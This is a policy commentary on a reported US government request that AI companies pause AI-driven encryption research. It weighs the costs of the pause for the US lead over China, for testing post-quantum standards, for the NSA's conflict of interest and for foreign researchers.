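Critics doubt that a pause would protect anyone for long. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", since foreign companies would carry on. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that leading companies and independent experts think research controls would harm national security. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that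 some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the American lead in this field, or about a third if the lead is six months, as some officials assume.

A pause could also leave flaws in the new post-quantum encryption standards undiscovered. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed. Governments are telling everyone to adopt the new standards quickly, so this is an especially bad time to stop testing them. If an AI model can find a serious weakness, it would be much better to learn about it before banks and hospitals finish switching.

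The request is more awkward because the NSA breaks foreign codes, and seeing new methods first would let it use them before anyone else knew about them. According to Faisal's summary of the Times report, the agency has also spent recent months running its own AI-driven tests of cryptographic standards. It may therefore be continuing research that it asked companies to stop. Sharing results with CAISI as well would reduce this conflict of interest a little, because CAISI belongs to NIST, which publishes the post-quantum standards and doesn't break foreign codes. VandeHei reports that the companies told both agencies about their progress.

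A short pause while officials prepare a public warning is fairly easy to defend. The case for a pause weakened after the government issued its warning on 2 December, and a longer one would need a clearer justification and an end date. Permanent rules would also need a firm legal basis, partly because of their effect on foreign staff. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Companies would then have to seek exemptions for them or give the work to Americans, and some of these researchers might take their skills to a foreign competitor.
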